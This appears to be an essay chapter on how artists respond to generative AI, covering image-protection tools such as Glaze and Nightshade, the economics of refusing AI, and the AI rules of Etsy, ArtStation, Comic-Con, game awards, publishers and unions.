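Some artists try to make their pictures useless to anyone who trains on them without permission. Glaze, which a team at the University of Chicago released in 2023, changes a picture's pixels before the artist posts it. Image models work with a numerical description of each picture, and Glaze searches for changes that people barely notice but that push this description towards another style. Anyone who fine-tunes a model on Ines's protected foxes should then get foxes in the wrong style. In *Glaze*, Shan and colleagues (2023) reported that the tool disrupted imitation more than 92% of the time in normal conditions, and more than 85% of the time when the imitator tried to get round it.

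The same team released Nightshade in January 2024 to discourage companies from training on unlicensed pictures. It alters a picture of a dog, for example, so that a model trained on it learns to associate the word "dog" with something else. In the team's tests, fewer than 100 such pictures could corrupt what one version of Stable Diffusion produced for a given prompt. Unlike Glaze, which can help a single artist, Nightshade depends on enough people posting altered pictures of the same subject. One of the queer artists liked it for a different reason, hoping that spoiled data would make the models produce stranger pictures.

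Other researchers have since defeated both programs. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024), by Hönig and colleagues, showed that simple methods, such as enlarging a picture with ordinary upscaling software, can get past Glaze and similar tools. *LightShed* (2025), by Foerster and colleagues, describes a program that recognised pictures treated with Nightshade 99.98% of the time and could remove most of the changes. The Chicago team has always warned that Glaze isn't a permanent solution.

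The artist is at a disadvantage because she has to choose her protection before she posts a picture, while an imitator can download it and wait for a better way to remove the changes. Glaze also doesn't protect the ten years of paintings that Ines posted before it existed. The newest commercial generators can imitate a single reference picture without fine-tuning, and their makers disclose so little about how they work that outsiders can't easily tell whether Glaze works against them. Jiang and colleagues note that researchers know little about how artists use these programs in practice.

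Running Glaze takes some computing time and sometimes leaves a visible texture in areas of flat colour. An artist who uses it keeps her commitment and doesn't harm other artists. It may still be worth using against a lazy imitator, but she shouldn't rely on it to protect work she would otherwise have kept offline.

### Leaving the trade or moving within it

In Jiang's survey, 61% of artists felt negative about the future of their careers and 17% felt positive. One costume designer and illustrator was planning a PhD outside art because employers were replacing artists with ChatGPT. An illustrator described younger artists "giving up because they don't see a future in art". The survey can't show how many artists have left, because former artists had little reason to answer it. Surveys of working professionals also miss them.

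One of the Chinese painters, a game artist, said in 2022 that AI was fine for amateurs but couldn't do what his studio did. By 2025 he had left a job that paid around 7,000 yuan, and he knew of people still in the industry who were being offered half that. He said employers had realized that AI could do in three minutes what had taken him a month. His story needs some caution because *Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art* lists him as having dropped out of the study after 2022, while *Where Does the Human End?* quotes him from 2025.

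Other artists stay in the trade and move to work that AI affects less. An illustrator who also makes traditional prints told Jiang and colleagues that the spread of AI pictures had brought in more customers, because people care about handmade things. A graphic designer was living on a single freelance contract so specialised that it was hard to replace, and put this down to luck. Such work can't absorb many people, because they would soon be competing for the same buyers.

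Artists who leave the profession avoid taking part in something they think is wrong, but their leaving can make refusal harder for those who stay. If 40 of 100 illustrators refuse AI, and 20 of them leave along with 5 of the others, only 20 of the remaining 75 refuse. The share falls from 40% to 27% without anyone changing their mind. A publisher will then find it easier to treat the refusers as eccentrics. Young people may cause a similar shift, because they are among the strongest objectors and the freest to choose another career. In Uppbeat's survey, 59.2% of those aged 16 to 24 felt negatively about heavy AI use by their peers, the highest share of any age group.

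### A change of mind or an excuse

An artist who refused AI in 2022 and uses it now may have reconsidered, or may have talked herself into what she needed to do. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discusses people who stop wanting what they can't have, like the fox in the fable who decides the grapes he can't reach are sour. Elster suggests that we can sometimes tell this apart from learning by imagining that the option becomes available again. Someone who has learned keeps the new view, while someone who has only adjusted to circumstances tends to return to the old one.

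If publishers went back to paying $1,500 for a cover and allowing ten days, the Chinese painter who said he had no choice would probably go back to drawing everything himself, since he never stopped thinking his own work was better. He knew he had given in and didn't rationalise it, which is closer to moral distress.

It also helps to ask whether the new reason answers the old objection. In 2022 many of the painters dismissed AI pictures as ugly and soulless. The pictures then improved, which gave painters good grounds to drop that complaint. But neither better pictures nor convenience answers the objection that companies took an artist's drawings without asking. The illustrator who called this stealing and later generated her backgrounds may have had reasons that she didn't give the researchers, but the ones she gave didn't answer her objection.

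The hobbyist who lets AI do her base colours had no clients, so money can't have biased her judgement, but she did have another motive, because she always got stuck on colouring. Freelancers who assume that clients can spot AI work have a more suspect reason, because it excuses what they were already doing and they could test it by asking the client.

Refusers can deceive themselves too. An illustrator and designer in Jiang's survey tried the tools and found that they "consistently failed" to produce anything usable. That is a sensible reason not to use them, but anyone who calls it a principle will have to decide whether to keep refusing when the tools improve. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* attributes artists' wholesale rejection of the technology partly to the stress of unemployment, accusations and contradictory pressures, so some refusers may have absorbed the view from those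 around them. A stronger example of principled refusal is the painter who tried Midjourney while it was still in testing and stopped on learning that its makers had used artists' work without permission. The painter was responding to new information that bore directly on the objection, and gave something up by stopping.

People also learn about a tool by using it, so an artist who changes her mind after adopting one isn't necessarily making excuses. But she will remember her earlier view in whatever form suits her later one. Ines could borrow the Chinese study's method and write down, before her next difficult commission, what she objects to and what would persuade her she was wrong. If a year later she is generating her underpaintings and none of the things that would have persuaded her have happened, she hasn't changed her mind, though need may still have justified her choice.

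## Rules set by marketplaces, prizes, publishers and unions

If a painter turns down a job that calls for a generated cover, the publisher can offer it to someone else. If a rule obliges every painter on the publisher's list to turn down such jobs, refusing no longer loses her the work.

Suppose the publisher hires only two painters, Ines and one rival. Each decides whether to generate drafts with AI, and the table shows what each then earns in a season, in thousands of dollars.

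| | Rival refuses | Rival uses AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ines refuses | Ines 10, rival 10 | Ines 5, rival 12 |
| Ines uses AI | Ines 12, rival 5 | Ines 7, rival 7 |

If the rival refuses to use AI, Ines earns 12 by using it and 10 by refusing. If he uses it, she earns 7 by using it and 5 by refusing. Using AI earns her 2 more whatever he does, and the same is true for him. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because if both follow their own interest, fees fall and each earns 7, when each would have earned 10 if neither had used AI.

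In this game, if Ines refuses to use AI while her rival uses it, she earns 2 less and his earnings rise from 7 to 12. If she refused out of solidarity with other painters, she has mostly helped the rival who uses AI.

Now suppose anyone who uses AI has to pay a penalty of 3. If the other painter refuses AI, a user earns 9 and a refuser earns 10. If the other painter uses it, a user earns 4 and a refuser earns 5. Refusing is therefore the best choice for both painters, so they earn 10 each and nobody pays the penalty. Any penalty above 2 has the same effect. With a penalty of 1, using AI is still the better choice, and both painters end up with 6, which is less than they would earn with no rule. A reward of more than 2 for refusing would also work, and a dependable premium for human-made work could provide it.

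The rule most helps an artist who would have refused anyway. Without it, Ines refuses alone and earns 5 while her rival earns 12. With it, both earn 10, so her income doubles even though she behaves the same way. Her rival loses 2, which gives him a reason to oppose the rule.

The rule is weaker in real markets than in this example with two painters. The painters could settle the matter in one conversation and would soon notice if one of them cheated, but thousands of illustrators in dozens of countries can't do either. A marketplace or prize can change artists' earnings only from work sold or entered there.

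Artists can also hide their use of AI. If the organisers catch one user in ten, the penalty has to exceed 20 to outweigh a gain of 2, and 20 is two seasons' income for a painter who keeps the rule. Mistaken accusations raise the required penalty further, because artists who refuse to use AI also risk being penalised.

The table also leaves out the buyers. When both painters use AI, their joint income falls from 20 to 14, and much of the missing 6 presumably goes to the publisher, and perhaps to readers, through cheaper covers. A rule that restores the old fees takes that money back, as a price cartel would, so artists need a better argument for the rule than their own income. If the companies wronged artists by training on their work, covers are cheap partly because nobody paid those artists, and buyers have a weaker claim to the saving. That argument supports a rule against models trained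 without consent, but not against licensed models.

### Etsy's two sets of rules

Etsy, an online marketplace known for handmade goods, changed its rules on AI twice within a week in October 2026. One change covered how sellers may use AI, and the other covered how Etsy may use sellers' pictures.

Morton (2026), in *Etsy Bans AI-Generated Patterns, Tightens Listing Photo Rules*, describes marketplace rules that Etsy announced on 22 October. Sellers may no longer offer AI-generated instructions, such as crochet patterns, recipes and woodworking plans, because a buyer may discover errors only after using time and materials to follow them. Etsy also banned fully automated listings and now expects sellers to prompt and select each item individually, though it didn't specify how much prompting or selection it requires. Most listings must include at least one photograph of the real object that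 hasn't been edited, cropped or straightened.

Etsy still allows AI-generated art if the seller discloses it and doesn't pass it off as handmade. *Our House Rules* lists "seller-prompted AI art" as an example of something a seller has designed. A policy built around buyers' complaints hardly addresses a generated print of a fox, because the print can't turn out to be unusable the way a crochet pattern can. Disclosure helps Ines a little if it lets buyers find her work, but the generated foxes stay on the same pages as hers. She also has to photograph her prints without cropping the picture, though she has never used AI.

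Etsy had a commercial reason to act. Morton reports that many active buyers told the company they couldn't tell which items involved AI, and that this was one of the top three reasons they didn't shop there more often. Etsy has 5.8 million active sellers. Andrei Hagiu, who studies platforms at Boston University, told Fortune that finding out how someone made a product is costly and that enforcement will be imperfect (Sataua, 2026, *Etsy's CEO rewrote its AI rules after sellers walked out*).

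The second change came on 26 October, when Etsy published new terms of use that took effect on 16 December. The terms let the company and its "third party partners and vendors" use sellers' content to develop and train AI, as The Straits Times' *Many Etsy sellers close up shop over site's new AI policy* (2026) reports. On 16 November an Etsy executive explained that the company used AI to detect fraud, improve search and build tools for sellers, but sellers kept leaving. Aaron Millard, a Canadian artist who makes pun-filled greeting cards, deleted a shop with eight years of history and 11,200 sales just before Christmas. Cognitive Surplus, which sells science-themed stationery, closed one with 67,000 sales.

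On 23 November Etsy's chief executive, Kruti Patel Goyal, added a promise not to train models "designed to replace your creativity" or to make copies of sellers' items. Okeke (2026), in *What Etsy sellers must know about new AI training rules*, compared the old and new terms. Sellers still grant a royalty-free, perpetual and irrevocable licence, and they cannot opt out of AI training. The new terms also forbid outsiders from collecting content on Etsy to train AI without the company's permission.

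Etsy's promise depends on the word "designed", because a model it builds to help sellers make advertising images might imitate Millard's cards quite well without being designed to. Still, the sellers gained something. Even 5,800 departures would have been only one seller in a thousand, so Etsy probably worried more about the publicity than about losing sellers, especially since it had advertised human creativity as one of its strengths only weeks earlier.

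The protest won a new promise for everyone who stayed on Etsy, while Millard lost his Christmas sales and told Sataua that he wasn't going back. This has the same structure as the two-illustrator game, with leaving in place of refusing. Elizabeth Pich and Jonathan Kunz, who draw the webcomic *War and Peas* and also closed their shop, objected particularly to the timing, because sellers had to decide during their busiest weeks.

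### ArtStation's slow change of mind

ArtStation hosts the portfolios of many professional game and film artists. In December 2022 its users filled the site with images protesting AI. 80 Level's *ArtStation's Artists Have United in Protest Against AI-Generated Images* quotes two users who made different demands. Jon Neimeister, the lead 2D artist on the game *Smite*, wanted at least proper tags and filters, because studios would stop looking for talent on a site full of AI-generated pictures. The other, a storyboard artist, wanted the pictures banned.

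ArtStation introduced a "NoAI" tag that artists could use to mark their work as unavailable for AI training. It said in *NoAI Tagging on Projects* that it had not made the tag the default because it didn't want to become a gatekeeper whose terms stifled AI research.

Nearly four years later, ArtStation made the tag automatic under a new owner. KitBash, which sells 3D art for games and films, bought the site from Epic Games in August 2026. In September it applied the tag to every new upload and to existing projects, according to 80 Level's *ArtStation Will Block AI Crawlers From Scraping Artists' Work*. Tagging existing projects helps artists who haven't opened their portfolio in years and would never have found the setting. Because a tag only records the artist's wishes, the company is also working with Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure firm, to block the programs that collect training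 data. It admits that nothing can make public pictures impossible to copy.

In *ArtStation Has New Owners*, Plunkett (2026) describes artists' reactions as somewhere between "finally" and "fine, but it's too late", since companies have had years to collect the work already posted there. Illustrators who join now benefit most because their best work isn't online yet.

ArtStation still permits AI-generated art. Since 9 November artists have had to declare on publishing whether a piece is mainly generated, mixed or made without generative AI, and visitors don't see work declared as AI-generated unless they change a setting. Artists who declare AI use therefore lose visibility, while those who conceal it can avoid this unless they are caught. Creative Bloq's *Is ArtStation's new AI art policy good enough?* describes how ArtStation relies on user reports to find undeclared work. On the "strict"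 setting, a few reports are enough to hide a picture. An artist like Ben Moran, whose hand-painted scene a forum's moderators thought was generated, could disappear from the searches of the art directors who care most about avoiding AI.

Other platforms have also had to choose between hiding material and banning it. Nexus Mods, a site where players share modifications to video games, refused in November 2026 to ban AI-generated ones. Its chief executive, Victor Folmann, argued that a ban would be impossible to enforce and would lead people to conceal their use of AI, according to Kerr (2026), in *Nexus Mods is "pro-human creativity" but anti-banning generative AI*. The site chose compulsory disclosure and a filter instead, according to GamesRadar+'s *Nexus Mods introduces "mandatory" AI disclosures*. In music, Spotify stopped recommending 50 million tracks that it regards as spam or "slop"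 but did not necessarily delete them, according to Holt (2026), in *Spotify is dancing around its AI 'slop and spam' problem*.

### Conventions and prizes

Conventions and prizes can be stricter than marketplaces because they handle far fewer works and the organisers meet the people who made them. San Diego Comic-Con used to let artists display AI-generated pictures in its art show if the pictures were not for sale and carried a label, which had to name any artist whose style the prompt had asked for. In early 2026 artists noticed the rule and protested. Twenty-four hours later the convention had banned work created "either partially or wholly" by AI, according to 404 Media's *Comic-Con Bans AI Art After Artist Pushback*.

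The old rule had some merit. It removed the profit, let visitors know which pictures were generated and provided a kind of credit that no image generator gives. Artists objected that it still allowed generated pictures beside the work of people who had earned their place, and made those pictures seem normal. The organiser of the art show told Tiana Oreglia, one of the first artists to complain, that the ban on sales was meant to discourage generated entries. He seemed to her to oppose AI himself, but he couldn't change the policy until artists complained loudly.

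The word "partially" makes the new rule much wider. It would cover Ines's fox if she let software add two centimetres of sky, and an organiser would struggle to tell. Organisers can act more easily when the use is open. At Dragon Con, a convention in Atlanta, they had called the police to escort out a vendor who was selling AI art.

The Indie Game Awards applied a similar rule after the fact. In December 2025 they named *Clair Obscur: Expedition 33*, a French role-playing game, Game of the Year and best debut, then withdrew both prizes within hours. The studio, Sandfall Interactive, had confirmed using generative AI for placeholder textures, which stand in until an artist paints the real ones. GamesBeat reports that some of them reached the released game and that the studio replaced them within five days. The prizes then went to *Blue Prince* and *Sorry We're Closed*, according to Outlook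 Respawn.

The Indie Game Awards disqualified *Expedition 33* over a false statement about its use of generative AI. The A.V. Club reports that when the studio entered the game, its representative agreed that no generative AI had been used in development, although the studio had told the Spanish newspaper *El País* in July that it had used some. Windows Central's *The Indie Game Awards disqualifies Expedition 33 for AI usage* called the line between acceptable and unacceptable AI use impossible to draw, but a prize can withdraw an award over a false statement without drawing that line.

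The loss did the game little visible harm. *Clair Obscur closes in on Game of the Year historic record* (Crecente, 2026) reports that it had won 334 Game of the Year awards by mid-January 2026, second only to *Elden Ring*. Losing one prize with strict rules among hundreds is a small penalty for a famous game, but it could be a large one for a three-person studio that needs a prize to find a publisher.

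In November 2026, 19 jurors of the Independent Games Festival, which had no rule against generative AI, declared that they would not vote for any game made with it, according to *Big Walk's LLM Disclosure Could Cost It Votes at the IGF Awards* (Kicevski, 2026). *Some IGF Jury Members Decline to Vote* (Kleffmann, 2026) adds that this includes games that used AI for programming. The jurors also asked the organisers to adopt a policy against AI, saying that many more entries used it than before, according to *We feel responsible to push past defeatism* (Kerr, 2026). Jurors can follow their consciences without a policy, but their abstentions would only lower the chances of some games. A festival rule would bind every entrant and tell studios whether their games were eligible before they paid to enter.

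One of the games that led to the jurors' decision was *Big Walk*, by the Australian studio House House. The studio disclosed that AI had produced under 0.1% of the game's code (LeBlanc, 2026, *House House Discloses AI Use For 'Under 0.1%' Of Big Walk's Code*). A studio that used far more AI without disclosing it would lose no votes.

### Galleries that reward AI work

Some institutions have given AI-made art the kind of recognition that the jurors want to withhold. In 2026 the National Portrait Gallery in London displayed AI-generated images in a new commission by the British artist and stage designer Es Devlin, according to May (2026) in *The National Portrait Gallery is hosting AI portraits*. In August a Belfast gallery's decision to show AI-generated art divided creative professionals, according to May (2026) in *Everyone in this AI art row has a point*.

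Such decisions can undo a penalty elsewhere. In the two-illustrator game, a penalty of 3 is enough to make refusing the better choice. If using AI also brings a chance of commissions and exhibitions worth 2 on average, the net penalty falls to 1, and using AI is again the better choice. Galleries also affect reputations. An art director who blacklists illustrators for using AI has a harder time justifying it once a national museum has commissioned work made with AI.

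A museum can answer that its job is to show what artists are making, including work that visitors dislike. Commissioning Devlin probably took no income from cover painters. This is a fair answer to artists who object out of solidarity, though a portrait painter who hoped for the commission may disagree. It doesn't address the objection about consent, because the museum gives the picture prestige however the company got its training data. A museum could partly address that objection by naming the model on the wall label and saying what its makers trained it on. Comic-Con asked exhibitors for similar disclosure before artists persuaded it to ban AI-generated pictures.

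### Publishers' contracts

A publisher's contract can restrict both the publisher and the illustrator. Illustrators often have to promise that the work is their own, and some publishers now also make them promise not to use generative AI. An illustrator who breaks the AI promise may have to return the fee and cover the publisher's losses, which could easily exceed the gain of 2 that a painter gets from using AI in the game.

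Wizards of the Coast, which publishes *Dungeons & Dragons* and the card game *Magic: The Gathering*, tightened its rules on AI in August 2023 after an illustrator used AI to polish pictures in one of its books. In January 2024 fans accused the company of using AI in an advertisement for *Magic*. Before it knew how its supplier had made the picture, the company publicly insisted that it was the work of people. It later admitted that AI components had got in through ordinary software such as Photoshop.

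Publishers less often make promises in return, such as not to train a model on an illustrator's sketches or generate the next cover in her style. Authors have more bargaining power than illustrators and can sometimes get such promises for them. In 2023 the Authors Guild published model contract clauses that require the author's consent before a publisher uses AI to design the cover. A novelist who insists on the clause does more for Ines than she can do by refusing, because the publisher wants the novel and could find another painter.

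Small publishers also set rules, and have few staff to enforce them. IFWG Publishing, which sells fantasy, horror and children's books, rejects generated work. Its *A Public Announcement Concerning Generative AI* (2026) complained that such submissions were increasing and wasting its editors' time, but gave no figures. If editors respond by accepting work only from people they already know, the rule will end up excluding honest beginners.

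### Union agreements

Union contracts come closest to the rule in the game because they bind every employer who signs, and a union can take a breach to arbitration. Screenwriters have the strongest terms on AI. After a strike of nearly five months in 2023, the Writers Guild of America won a contract under which studios could not require writers to use generative AI and had to tell them when material the studio gave them was AI-generated. Writers could use AI if the studio agreed. An equivalent contract for illustrators would let Ines refuse to generate drafts with AI and require clients to tell her when a mood board was AI-made.

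The Animation Guild, which represents artists at Hollywood studios, approved a contract in December 2024 that gave members notice of AI use and a chance to discuss it, but employers could still require them to use the tools. A concept artist who objects can use the notice to prepare her case or look for another job. Several members of the guild's own negotiating committee urged a vote against the contract because they considered the protection too weak, but about three-quarters of voters approved it.

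Video game performers in the actors' union SAG-AFTRA struck for almost eleven months before the union reached a deal in 2025. The deal requires companies to get performers' consent before making a digital replica of their voice or body, and it lets performers suspend that consent during a strike. Painters have no equivalent power over image models, because developers can't easily remove one painter's influence after training. At ZeniMax, a game publisher owned by Microsoft, a testers' union won a promise that the company would notify it and bargain when AI might affect members' work.

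None of these agreements covers Ines, who is self-employed. Competition law also limits what she and her rival may agree. In 1990 the US Supreme Court ruled against Washington lawyers who had jointly refused to take court-appointed cases until the city raised their fees. Illustrators who agreed on a minimum price for a cover could face the same charge, though a joint refusal for reasons of conscience would probably be easier to defend. Since 2022 the European Commission has let self-employed people who work alone bargain together in some circumstances, for instance with a much larger client.

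### Campaigns and lawsuits

Artists who can't bargain with a company can still embarrass it or sue it. The concept artist Karla Ortiz, for example, criticised Comic-Con's art-show policy to her large social media following, testified to a US Senate subcommittee in 2023, and is one of the artists suing Stability AI and Midjourney.

These methods work at very different speeds. Comic-Con changed its rule in a day and Etsy revised its terms in four weeks, while ArtStation took almost four years. The artists' lawsuit began in January 2023, and the hearing on whether they may sue on behalf of others is not until September 2027. The organisations that changed fastest depend on artists for their reputation. Companies that sell image generators depend on artists much less, so a campaign that works on a convention may have no effect on Midjourney.

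A court can force a company that ignores campaigns to change its practices, but a lawsuit may end in a payment instead of a rule. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, to settle authors' claims over pirated copies. The settlement compensated authors for past copying but didn't require Anthropic to ask permission before training on books it had bought.

Campaigns also take up their organisers' time, and most of the benefit goes to others. Rob Biddulph, a children's illustrator with a national award, told TechRadar's *I don't think this is a fight that artists can afford* that artists couldn't afford to walk away. He can probably spare an afternoon for an interview more easily than a beginner with three small jobs due that week. Established artists do much of the campaigning on behalf of people who can't, but they also have more say over what the rules protect.

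### Objections and replies

One objection is that the rules protect people who have already succeeded. Painters' guilds in seventeenth-century Dutch towns restricted who could sell pictures locally, partly in the name of quality, and their members benefited from having less competition. A ban on AI art would likewise exclude many of the new sellers on the stock-image marketplace that Goldberg and Lam studied. Comic-Con's ban covers individuals exhibiting in the art show but not Marvel, which promotes its films elsewhere in the building and used AI for the titles of its series *Secret Invasion*.

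Supporters can reply that these rules ban a method rather than people, since anyone may enter a picture they drew. That is true, but not everyone can spend years learning to draw well. A better reply is that beginners who draw depend on the small commissions that clients replace first with AI, so a rule that preserves some of those jobs may help them more than it helps a famous illustrator. The criticism about Marvel is harder to answer, and it is a reason to extend the rules to studios.

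Rules can also exclude disabled artists. The wording "either partially or wholly" has no exception for a painter who has lost much of the use of her hands and generates part of a picture because she can't paint it. Organisers could grant exemptions on request, as they do for other access needs, but she would have to describe her condition to strangers and might face resentment from other exhibitors. Separate categories for mixed work would avoid both problems, though they might carry less prestige. Rules about training, such as ArtStation's default tag, put no burden on her.

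Some people who raise this objection do not speak for disabled artists. In 2024 the organisers of National Novel Writing Month, an annual challenge to write a novel in November, said that condemning AI outright was ableist and classist. Disabled writers were among those who protested, resenting the suggestion that they needed AI to write. The objection is strongest when it comes from an artist who has asked for an exemption and not received one.

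The most damaging objection to bans is that they penalize artists who admit using AI but miss those who hide it. House House lost votes because it disclosed a tiny amount of AI use, and many freelancers told Hwang and colleagues that a client's ban gave them a reason not to disclose theirs. If enough honest artists leave or stay silent, a prize that forbids AI could end up with more hidden use than one that only asks about it.

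Supporters of bans can reply that most rules work on people who intend to obey them. Many illustrators would rather not use AI and do so only because rivals might. A clear rule reassures them even if a few rivals cheat, and it spares them from deciding alone how much AI is acceptable. This works only while cheating stays uncommon, because once most artists suspect that most others cheat, each has the same reason to use AI as they would without a penalty.

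Organisers can also punish lying about AI more heavily than using it. A festival could require every studio to declare what it generated, show the declaration to jurors, and disqualify only studios that made false statements. Under that rule, Sandfall would still have lost its prizes. House House might still lose some votes, but it would have no reason to regret its disclosure.
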